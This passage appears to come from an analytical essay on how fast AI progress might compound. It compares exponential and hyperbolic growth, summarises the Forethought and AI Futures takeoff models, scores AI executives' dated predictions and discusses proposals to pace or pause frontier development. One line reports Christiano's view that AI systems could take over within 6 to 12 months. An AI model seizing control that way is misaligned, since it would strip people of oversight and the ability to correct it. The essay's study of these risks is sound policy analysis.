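| Exponential | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | never |
| Exponential, sped up tenfold | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | never |
| Double exponential | 3.0 years | 3.9 years | 4.4 years | never |
| Hyperbola, p = 1.05 | 8.4 years | 14 years | 19 years | 29 years |
| Hyperbola, p = 1.5 | 2.8 years | 2.9 years | 2.9 years | 2.9 years |

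The sped-up exponential is the fastest path to a thousandfold gain, and it has no singularity. It gets there after a year, when the hyperbola with p = 1.5 has grown only 2.3-fold. The hyperbola overtakes the exponential only about an hour before the hyperbola's singularity, when both have grown nearly 500-million-fold. If AI reaches some limit before then, the exponential will have been ahead the whole time.

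The hyperbola with p = 1.05 is slower still. By the time it has grown a thousandfold, its percentage growth rate is only 41 percent higher than at the start. It would overtake the sped-up exponential only after growing by a factor of about 10^87.

The comparison favours the exponential because only the exponential got a tenfold boost. With the same boost, the hyperbola with p = 1.5 would reach a thousandfold gain in a little over three months. A forecast of takeoff speed needs the initial boost, the exponent and the level at which growth stops.

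### Forethought's estimate

Davidson and Houlden built their Forethought model around those three quantities. The model starts when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast. They hold computing power constant, so all further progress comes from software.

The first parameter is the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software would improve 2 to 32 times as fast as it did in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Increasing research labour 900-fold speeds up progress by much less than that, because researchers duplicate work and wait for experiments. In a simple economic model, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and having each one think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, to about 15. Survey answers from five AI researchers imply a speed-up of 10 or 28, depending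 on how the question was asked. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because earlier AI systems would already have made some of the easiest improvements.

The second parameter determines whether progress then accelerates. Davidson and Houlden began with returns to research of 1.4, measured in computer vision. They raised this to 4 because better training methods make AI more capable as well as cheaper, and because developers also improve models after the main training run. They then lowered it to 1.2 to allow for a fixed supply of chips and for ideas getting harder to find. Their final range is 0.4 to 3.6, and 58 percent of it, on the logarithmic scale they use, is above 1, the threshold for acceleration. Their estimate of a roughly 60 percent chance of acceleration comes from this share, so it depends on every one of those adjustments.

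The third is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, which they put at 6 to 16 factors of ten. They estimate that training the first fully automated researchers would take 100 to a million times as much computing as a human brain uses to learn over a lifetime. They then add 4 to 10 factors of ten for learning more efficiently than people do, for instance by using better data or methods that a brain can't physically carry out. They say this involves a fair amount of guesswork. The total improvement would equal 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace of about tenfold a year.

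Running the model many times with values drawn from these ranges gives the following chances:

| AI progress at recent rates | Compressed into a year or less | Compressed into four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60 percent | about 40 percent |
| At least 10 years | about 20 percent | about 10 percent |

The first figure depends little on acceleration. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power, so software alone would need six years' worth of its usual progress to match three years of overall progress. A sixfold initial speed-up would achieve that in one year even if the pace never rose again. Their range for the initial speed-up implies a 60 percent chance of one that large, which matches the first figure. In the full model, the runs that later accelerate and those that later slow down roughly cancel out.

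Acceleration matters more for the extreme outcome, ten years of progress in one. If the pace stays constant, that outcome requires both a twentyfold speed-up and enough room for software to improve. The estimated ranges imply about a 10 percent chance that both conditions hold, while the full model gives the extreme outcome an 18 percent chance.

Their median values also correspond to a growth exponent of 1.05, the slower hyperbola in the comparison above. They assume that software has recently been doubling every three months. Starting from that rate, the hyperbola would reach infinity in about seven years. With the same exponent and the median speed-up of 8, software initially doubles every 11 days, and the singularity is 11 months away.

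The model has a ceiling, so neither date is a forecast. Each doubling of software lowers the returns to research by a fixed amount, until they reach zero at the limit. If returns start at 1.2, they fall below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit, and progress slows from there. Davidson and Houlden also assume that the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing power is 1. If the true value is well below 1, they probably overestimate the initial speed-up.

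Three years of AI progress in one year would be like going from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, or from ChatGPT to OpenAI's reasoning model o3, in a single year. Each of those advances took about three years. An estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt implies that six years' worth of progress could turn 30,000 AI researchers working at 30 times human speed into 30 million much more capable ones working at 120 times human speed.

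They think it is implausible that AI could make more than 30 years of progress in one year without a completely new approach. If they are right, takeoff would be far slower than Bostrom's "fast takeoff", but still quick enough that a government might pass only one budget during it.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, emphasizes the quality of AI researchers more than their number. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a company's coding. In the second, it acquires research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. This stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher that makes human researchers obsolete. The third stage is the intelligence explosion, which ends as AI approaches the limits of intelligence.

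In the third stage, each improvement in taste gets more out of every experiment, but further improvements get harder to find. If the first effect is stronger, each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research takes less time than the last, even with no extra chips. The project calls this a "taste-only singularity". With its median settings, each doubling would instead take 20 percent longer than the one before. The doublings get shorter in 38 percent of simulations. In 17 percent, they shrink at least as quickly as in the model behind *AI 2027*, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the last.

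If the first doubling took a month, ten doublings would take 26 months at the median setting and just over three months at the *AI 2027* setting. Progress is faster in the full model, because companies also keep adding chips. Eli Lifland, one of its developers, gave a 30 percent chance that AI would go from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60 percent chance that it would take under three years, although the median settings gave no taste-only singularity.

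The project's forecast dates have moved much earlier since then. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo estimated a 50 percent chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. The latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), was published on 10 November. It predicts that such a researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

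The main reason was METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's settings had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. When they kept only the simulations that matched the new figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gave July or September. The forecast for 2027 therefore doesn't require growth to speed up again.

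The step from superhuman research to general superintelligence is more doubtful. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR measured only the automation of AI research. AI could become excellent at AI research and still lack the data it needs to master other fields, and nothing in the study shows otherwise. This is a good objection to the second half of the November forecast, but it does little to weaken the first half.

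Christiano, once the best-known advocate of slow takeoff, is now among those expecting very rapid progress soon. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

### Leads and warning time

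Ord argues that even a plain tenfold speed-up would bring many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion. AI capabilities could outpace safety research, company decision-making and society's understanding of the technology. Each new model could be a bigger jump from the last, so people would have less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. The leading developer could also pull further ahead of a rival only a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

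The next table shows how long each path takes to go from a tenfold to a thousandfold gain, as a rough measure of warning time. It also shows how far ahead the leader is when it reaches a thousandfold gain, if a rival follows the same path three months later.

| Path | Time from 10-fold to 1,000-fold | Leader's capability relative to rival's |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 6.6 years | 1.2 times |
| Exponential, sped up tenfold | 8 months | 5.7 times |
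| Double exponential | 15 months | 3.5 times |
| Hyperbola, p = 1.05 | 5.3 years | 1.3 times |
| Hyperbola, p = 1.5 | 10 months | 14 times |

The ratio between the two developers stays constant on any exponential path but keeps growing on the others. On the p = 1.5 hyperbola, the rival would have grown only 133-fold by the time the leader reached infinity. Up to a thousandfold gain, however, the sped-up exponential gives less warning than either hyperbola and a much bigger lead than the p = 1.05 hyperbola.

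These figures apply only if the rival can't copy or steal the leader's work. Lifland and colleagues think China probably could steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself.

A lead also doesn't get longer in calendar time when it becomes worth more. A developer three months ahead can spend at most three months on extra safety work before the rival catches up, whichever path they are both on. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement.

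In July, 1,386 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

Without a model, it is hard to guess how much a given rule would delay superintelligence. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model for their own AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted, would delay it by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

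### Small changes in p

The time to a thousandfold gain depends much less on p than the date of a singularity does. With an initial doubling time of one year, a thousandfold gain takes 11.9 years if p is 0.95, 10 years if it is 1 and 8.4 years if it is 1.05. Raising p from 0.95 to 1.05 brings the thousandfold gain forward by only three and a half years, even though it means that growth reaches infinity in 29 years instead of never.

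The value of p matters more for larger gains. Raising p from 0.95 to 1.05 halves the time to a million-fold gain, from about 29 years to 14. A larger increase, from 1.05 to 1.5, cuts the time to even a thousandfold gain from 8.4 years to 2.8. A rough estimate of p may therefore be good enough for planning a few years of moderate growth, but not for predicting how an explosion ends.

Detailed forecasting models have a similar weakness. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes the February version of the AI Futures Model, which had 33 parameters. Changing the one that governs whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially could move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that disagreement about this trend could lead to vastly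 different predictions. They added another way to set the date, based on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. This makes the date depend less on time horizons, but it still depends on how quickly the speed-up grows.

Mowshowitz concludes from this sensitivity that a plan is bad if it assumes superintelligence won't arrive in 2027, or if it has no fallback in case superintelligence takes longer.

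## How statements by AI company leaders shape expectations

Far more people have heard that Sam Altman thinks we are in the singularity than have seen a takeoff model. Investors, officials and people choosing a career often have to judge such statements without any data of their own. The executives know things that outsiders don't, but they also benefit when people believe them.

### What leaders can see

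Leaders of AI companies use new models months before anyone else does. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, October 2025), Altman discussed what GPT-6 might do for science and said that laboratories would not get it that year. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model because of preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI described this in a public post a month later.

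They also see how their own researchers' work is changing. According to the same post, several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions, apparently because coding agents now fix most of the problems. Outsiders can learn about such changes only if the company tells them.

Some leaders have also made correct forecasts before. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei recalled that he and some colleagues noticed in 2019 and 2020 that models improved predictably with more computing power and data. Models then cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and the group forecast that the trend would continue up to $10 billion. Many people did not believe this at the time.

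Seeing the next model early helps an executive predict the next few months, but it provides little evidence about whether returns to research will stay above 1 through the next ten doublings, which nobody has observed yet.

### What leaders stand to gain

Altman announced OpenAI's timetable for an automated AI researcher in a livestream in October 2025. Shah (2025) notes in *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman* that the company had just completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise capital. It also had a lot to raise, as the headline of MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* shows.

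Anthropic's warnings have come at similar moments. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion when it called in June 2026 for the industry to be able to pause. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei's November essay appeared less than two weeks after the shares began trading.

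A reputation for caution also helps with hiring. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then tend to become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this approach but cautions that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name a safety practice as their reason even if it wasn't.

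Established companies can also benefit from regulation, because they can afford to comply with rules that would put a smaller rival out of business. Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. But some of his proposals don't fit the accusation of regulatory capture well, because they would add to Anthropic's own burdens. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than Congress does, and he wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness even when they have followed the rules.

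These motives don't show that a claim is false. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI progress is speeding up, and that executives would say so 90 percent of the time if it were true and 60 percent of the time if it weren't. Hearing them say it should raise the outsider's estimate slightly, to 60 percent. It would be evidence against a speed-up only if executives were more likely to announce one when it wasn't happening.

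A claim can also be both self-serving and roughly right. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His company, Anthropic, was two months from a stock market listing, but METR's outside study of Anthropic in November broadly supported his claim.

### How dated predictions have turned out

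The table lists predictions that are specific enough to score, or will be when they fall due.

| Who and when | Prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | June to September 2025 | Miss |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may be" writing "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Didn't happen, but he had hedged |
| Musk | AI smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Miss |
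| Altman, October 2025 | "plausible" that OpenAI will have "an intern-level AI research assistant" | September 2026 | Hit, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| Altman, October 2025 | "a chance" that GPT-6 "can really do" science | No date | Largely right |
| Altman, October 2025 | "plausible" that OpenAI will have "a legitimate AI researcher" | March 2028 | Open |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI that "autonomously builds the next" generation may be 1–2 years away | January 2027 to January 2028 | Open |
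| Clark, May 2026 | Over 60 percent chance that an AI fully trains its successor | End of 2028 | Open |

Amodei's prediction about code has had the most scrutiny. He made it at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025 without saying whose code he meant. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written a little over seven months later, interprets the prediction charitably as covering only Anthropic's code. It estimates that even at Anthropic, AI was writing about 50 percent of the code that engineers merged into the company's shared codebase, though a minority of teams had reached 90 percent.

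The share kept rising, from low single digits in February 2025 to more than 80 percent by May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Amodei was therefore right about a very large change that many programmers would have dismissed, but wrong about its date by at least several months. Redwood Research guessed that the prediction would come true after 9 to 15 months, two to three times as long as the 4.5-month midpoint of Amodei's range.

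His later claims about the prediction are more of a problem. In the autumn of 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, and only when pressed added that this applied to many teams, "not uniformly". Journalists reported the claim without that qualification. Redwood Research concludes that people shouldn't put much trust in his off-the-cuff statements, though it does trust precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. When The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade the prediction, it gave an F.

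Amodei said that in twelve months AI "may be" writing essentially all code. *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) dropped the hedge in a caption, which stated that it would. An executive who says "may" can expect some of the audience to hear "will", and can deny having said "will" if the prediction doesn't come true in time.

Even a correct forecast of AI's share of code would have been weak evidence about compounding. Redwood Research guessed that engineers whose AI wrote 90 percent of their code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter in mid-2026 as before 2025, yet METR estimated that the pace of progress had only doubled.

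Altman's prediction about a research intern is harder to score because it did not define "intern-level." Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* traces the prediction to the October 2025 livestream. When OpenAI declared success in September 2026, it defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also judged the result itself, and Fortune (2026) specified that the company had met the goal according to its own metrics. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded, and its published figure on human intervention covers tasks of four to eight hours, not the multi-day tasks included in its definition.

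Altman's prediction should still count as correct, because agents at OpenAI were clearly doing work that a junior researcher would otherwise have done. But he was forecasting his own company's main research project, so the prediction was partly a plan. Meeting it shows that he can judge what OpenAI can build in a year, but is weaker evidence that he can judge where the whole field is going.

His remark about GPT-6 has also held up. He told the economist Tyler Cowen that GPT-5 showed "tiny glimmers" of new science and that there was "a chance" its successor would make a much bigger leap. A year later, OpenAI's models were proving long-standing conjectures. However, he took no risk, because a claim that something has a chance of happening can't be proved wrong. In the same interview, he said that a significant division of OpenAI could be 85 percent run by AI within a "small single-digit number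 of years", which gives that prediction until the early 2030s to come true.

Musk's forecast was clearly wrong. At the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best models, had a time horizon of only about five hours. The summary of Musk's forecast comes from *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), published by AI Forecast Ledger, a tracking site that names no author. By early September, the site had settled five forecasts and judged one correct and four wrong. Musk, Altman and Amodei each made one of the wrong forecasts. Altman's was that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. One in five is not a fair estimate of executives' accuracy, because the site picks the most prominent predictions and includes one by an academic about radiologists.

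Hassabis is the hardest to score because his remark about the "foothills of the singularity" had no date or measure. The Ledger's only correct forecast was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A Google DeepMind system did so, scoring 35 out of 42 points.

The executives' missed predictions were all too early, by months or more. Independent forecasters, however, have recently underestimated the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra's January forecast for AI time horizons looked much too low by March, and the AI Futures Project moved its predicted dates earlier several times in 2026. So an outsider has reason to add time to an executive's deadline, but little reason to expect that the predicted event won't happen.

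### Did anyone change their mind?

Executives can only shape expectations if people act differently after hearing them, and this is difficult to separate from coincidence. For example, Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent, at $98.85, on the morning Amodei published his November essay, according to Reuters figures quoted in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). The timing alone does not show that investors were responding to the essay.

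But the shares had fallen below $83 the week before. An 8 percent rise to $98.85 means they started the day at about $91.50, so they had already gained more than 10 percent before the essay came out. Moves of 8 percent were not unusual for this stock. To find the essay's effect, a researcher would need to subtract the movement of the market and of similar companies, and do the same for many other announcements. The essay also announced a delay to the company's next product, so it isn't obvious which way the price should have moved.

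There is better evidence that company statements affect the language people use. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that use of the phrase "recursive self-improvement" surged on social media after Anthropic's June report on how much of its code Claude was writing. People were specifically discussing that report, so it probably caused the surge, but this doesn't show what they believed about recursive self-improvement.

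The clearest response to Amodei's September essay came from other executives. He published it on a Saturday morning, and by that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with it, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia had dissented two days earlier. The three who agreed were answering Amodei directly, though they may already have held the same view and been waiting for someone else to go first.

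Professional forecasters seem to respond more to measurements than to executives' statements. In November, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier and gave METR's study of Anthropic as the main reason, although Amodei had been saying much the same since September. But the project is one small group that follows the companies closely, and people with less time may rely more on what executives say.

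Expectations could matter most through investment, because investors who expect rapid progress can help bring it about by funding more chips. If they lost faith and spending on chips stopped growing, Genewein and colleagues' figures imply that effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of 11.25-fold, doubling every 5.5 months instead of every 3.4. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, because researchers would have fewer new chips for experiments.

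Executives make this case to investors. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the cost of a given level of AI was falling about fourfold a year, while spending rose about tenfold because smarter models are worth more. Altman told Cowen that the most interesting argument against an AI bubble is that nobody knows how far intelligence can go beyond the human level, an argument that investors who accept it could use to justify spending almost any sum.

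It is hard to tell how much investment AI company leaders' statements have attracted, because sales figures, benchmark results and new models come out in the same weeks and would attract investment anyway. To separate the two effects, one would need to find investors who had heard only the statements or only the news.

### From a company report to proposals for law

The link between talk of self-improvement and policy is easier to trace because the same people and phrases recur. In May 2026, Jack Clark gave his 60 percent forecast to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and Anthropic said it saw "early signs" of AI speeding up its own development. In June, Clark and Marina Favaro published the report on Claude's share of the code, arguing that AI systems might soon build their successors without people and that the world should have a verifiable way to pause. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could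 soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that the company planned to take the subject to lawmakers in the following months. That month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also cited AI's share of coding at the major companies as a reason for faster policymaking and compared politicians to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-moving tree.

Politicians were already reading forecasts from outside AI companies. Vice President JD Vance had read the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In early July, the project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040.

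*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter that followed, said that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. It called for tools that would let everyone slow down together, since no company or country will want to do so alone, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Shengjia Zhao, a signatory, warned that badly designed tools could make things worse. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who also signed, wrote in a comment of "the coming intelligence explosion".

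Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic endorsed the letter and said its own June research pointed to the same need. Amodei, Clark and the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, signed the letter.

In late September, a group that included Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic published a white paper. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports the group's claim that once AI reaches expert level at research, one developer could run a workforce equal to millions of top human researchers. In one scenario, a year's worth of advances takes weeks. The group called for mandatory incident reports, independent evaluators and ways to pause some kinds of AI work.

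They also said that an explosion is far from certain, for much the same reasons as the sceptics. Their scenario of a year of progress in five weeks doesn't need a singularity, because it is about a tenfold speed-up, which a steeper exponential would produce.

In his November essay, Amodei turned these concerns into an outline for legislation with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators with employee-like access inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement (the 60-to-90-day waiting period), and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He described self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI writes code that filters data, as it has for years. At the other, each model builds the next without human involvement or understanding, which he says AI can't do yet.

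Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to his September proposal for embedded evaluators, and that the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He doesn't claim that his essay caused either. Officials might have been responding only to the several serious accidents in the same months, including the break-in at Hugging Face.

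Some of the same people are behind the June report, the July letter, the September essay, the white paper and the November essay, so these are not five separate warnings. The signatures show that many well-informed people share the worry. But much of the evidence that AI is speeding up research comes from inside OpenAI and Anthropic, and repeating it in five documents doesn't make it stronger.

### Words and costly acts

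An executive can call for caution without giving anything up. Giving up time or money is stronger evidence of sincerity, since an executive who didn't mean what they said would be less willing to do it. The most prominent example is Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model from November to January.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says Anthropic will delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, for at least six weeks. The delay gives the company time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it.

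Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the 42-day delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model underestimates this slightly. The effect is small because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff and AI agents can keep running experiments and finding better methods, so the AI model that starts training in January will be better than the one that would have started in November.

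Anthropic's 14-day waiting period has a larger effect in the same model, even though it sounds like a smaller measure. If the company kept it throughout takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait applies to every new AI model and acts directly on the feedback loop. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by about three and a half to five months.

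In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait almost laughable. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. Lifland, by contrast, calls the wait "non-negligible" and sees value in practising the technique before it matters more.

These criticisms are about how much the acts achieve, not whether Amodei is sincere. A company can make a real sacrifice for something that barely reduces the danger. The delay is decent evidence that Anthropic's leaders worry about the security of their next model, but it isn't evidence about the growth exponent, because they would have had the same reason to delay if progress were merely exponential.

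A pause can also slow a company less than it appears to, because the company can move its chips to other work. OpenAI has published unusually good data on this. After it restricted Astra in August, the computing power it used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by a further 59 percent in a week. But the amount used for other models rose by 17 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the fall. Those figures imply that the total dropped by only about 2 percent. OpenAI concludes that any plan to slow AI progress has to consider where the restricted computing power will go.

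OpenAI gave up more in its earlier pause. For two weeks after the July accident, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and total computing for such training fell sharply. By Amodei's account, Anthropic has a longer history of holding back. It delayed the first version of Claude for about six months in 2022, and may have missed the success that ChatGPT had instead.

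Letting in outside evaluators may be the most useful of these acts for people who want to know whether progress is compounding. It takes little time and lets others check the executives' claims, as METR did in November.

### What would make a claim of compounding testable

OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Its own first attempt mostly measures agents' activity, which shows how much more companies would need to publish. OpenAI also uses "researcher" in its post to mean anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or maintain equipment.

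A leader who says that AI research is compounding faster than exponentially would have to publish at least these:

- the date of each doubling in efficiency, on a measure that doesn't change, such as the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level;
- how the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments changed between those dates;
- how long one trip round the research loop took each time, from an idea to a model that helps with the next idea;
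- the results of experiments that compare research with and without AI, repeated as the AI improves.

With these records, outsiders could check a specific claim. Suppose a leader said that the growth exponent was 1.2 and that the next doubling would take six months with staff and chips held constant. The two doublings after that should take 5.2 and 4.5 months, so all three would take just under 16 months, compared with 18 if growth were exponential. Because staff and chips are growing, outsiders would need the second item on the list to correct for that.

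The leader would also have to give the numbers in advance. Redwood Research asks executives for predictions that can be checked within 3 to 12 months and have clear criteria for success. It suggests putting the important figures in official documents instead of interviews. It also promises to praise executives who make such predictions, because an executive who gets an F for a specific forecast may decide to make only vague forecasts.

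The test needs only dates and ratios. Companies will object that the data would help their competitors, and OpenAI says it has to balance openness against security and trade secrets. But a company could report that its computing power for experiments had grown 2.3-fold since the last doubling, and let an embedded evaluator confirm the figure, without revealing how many chips it owns or how its algorithms work.
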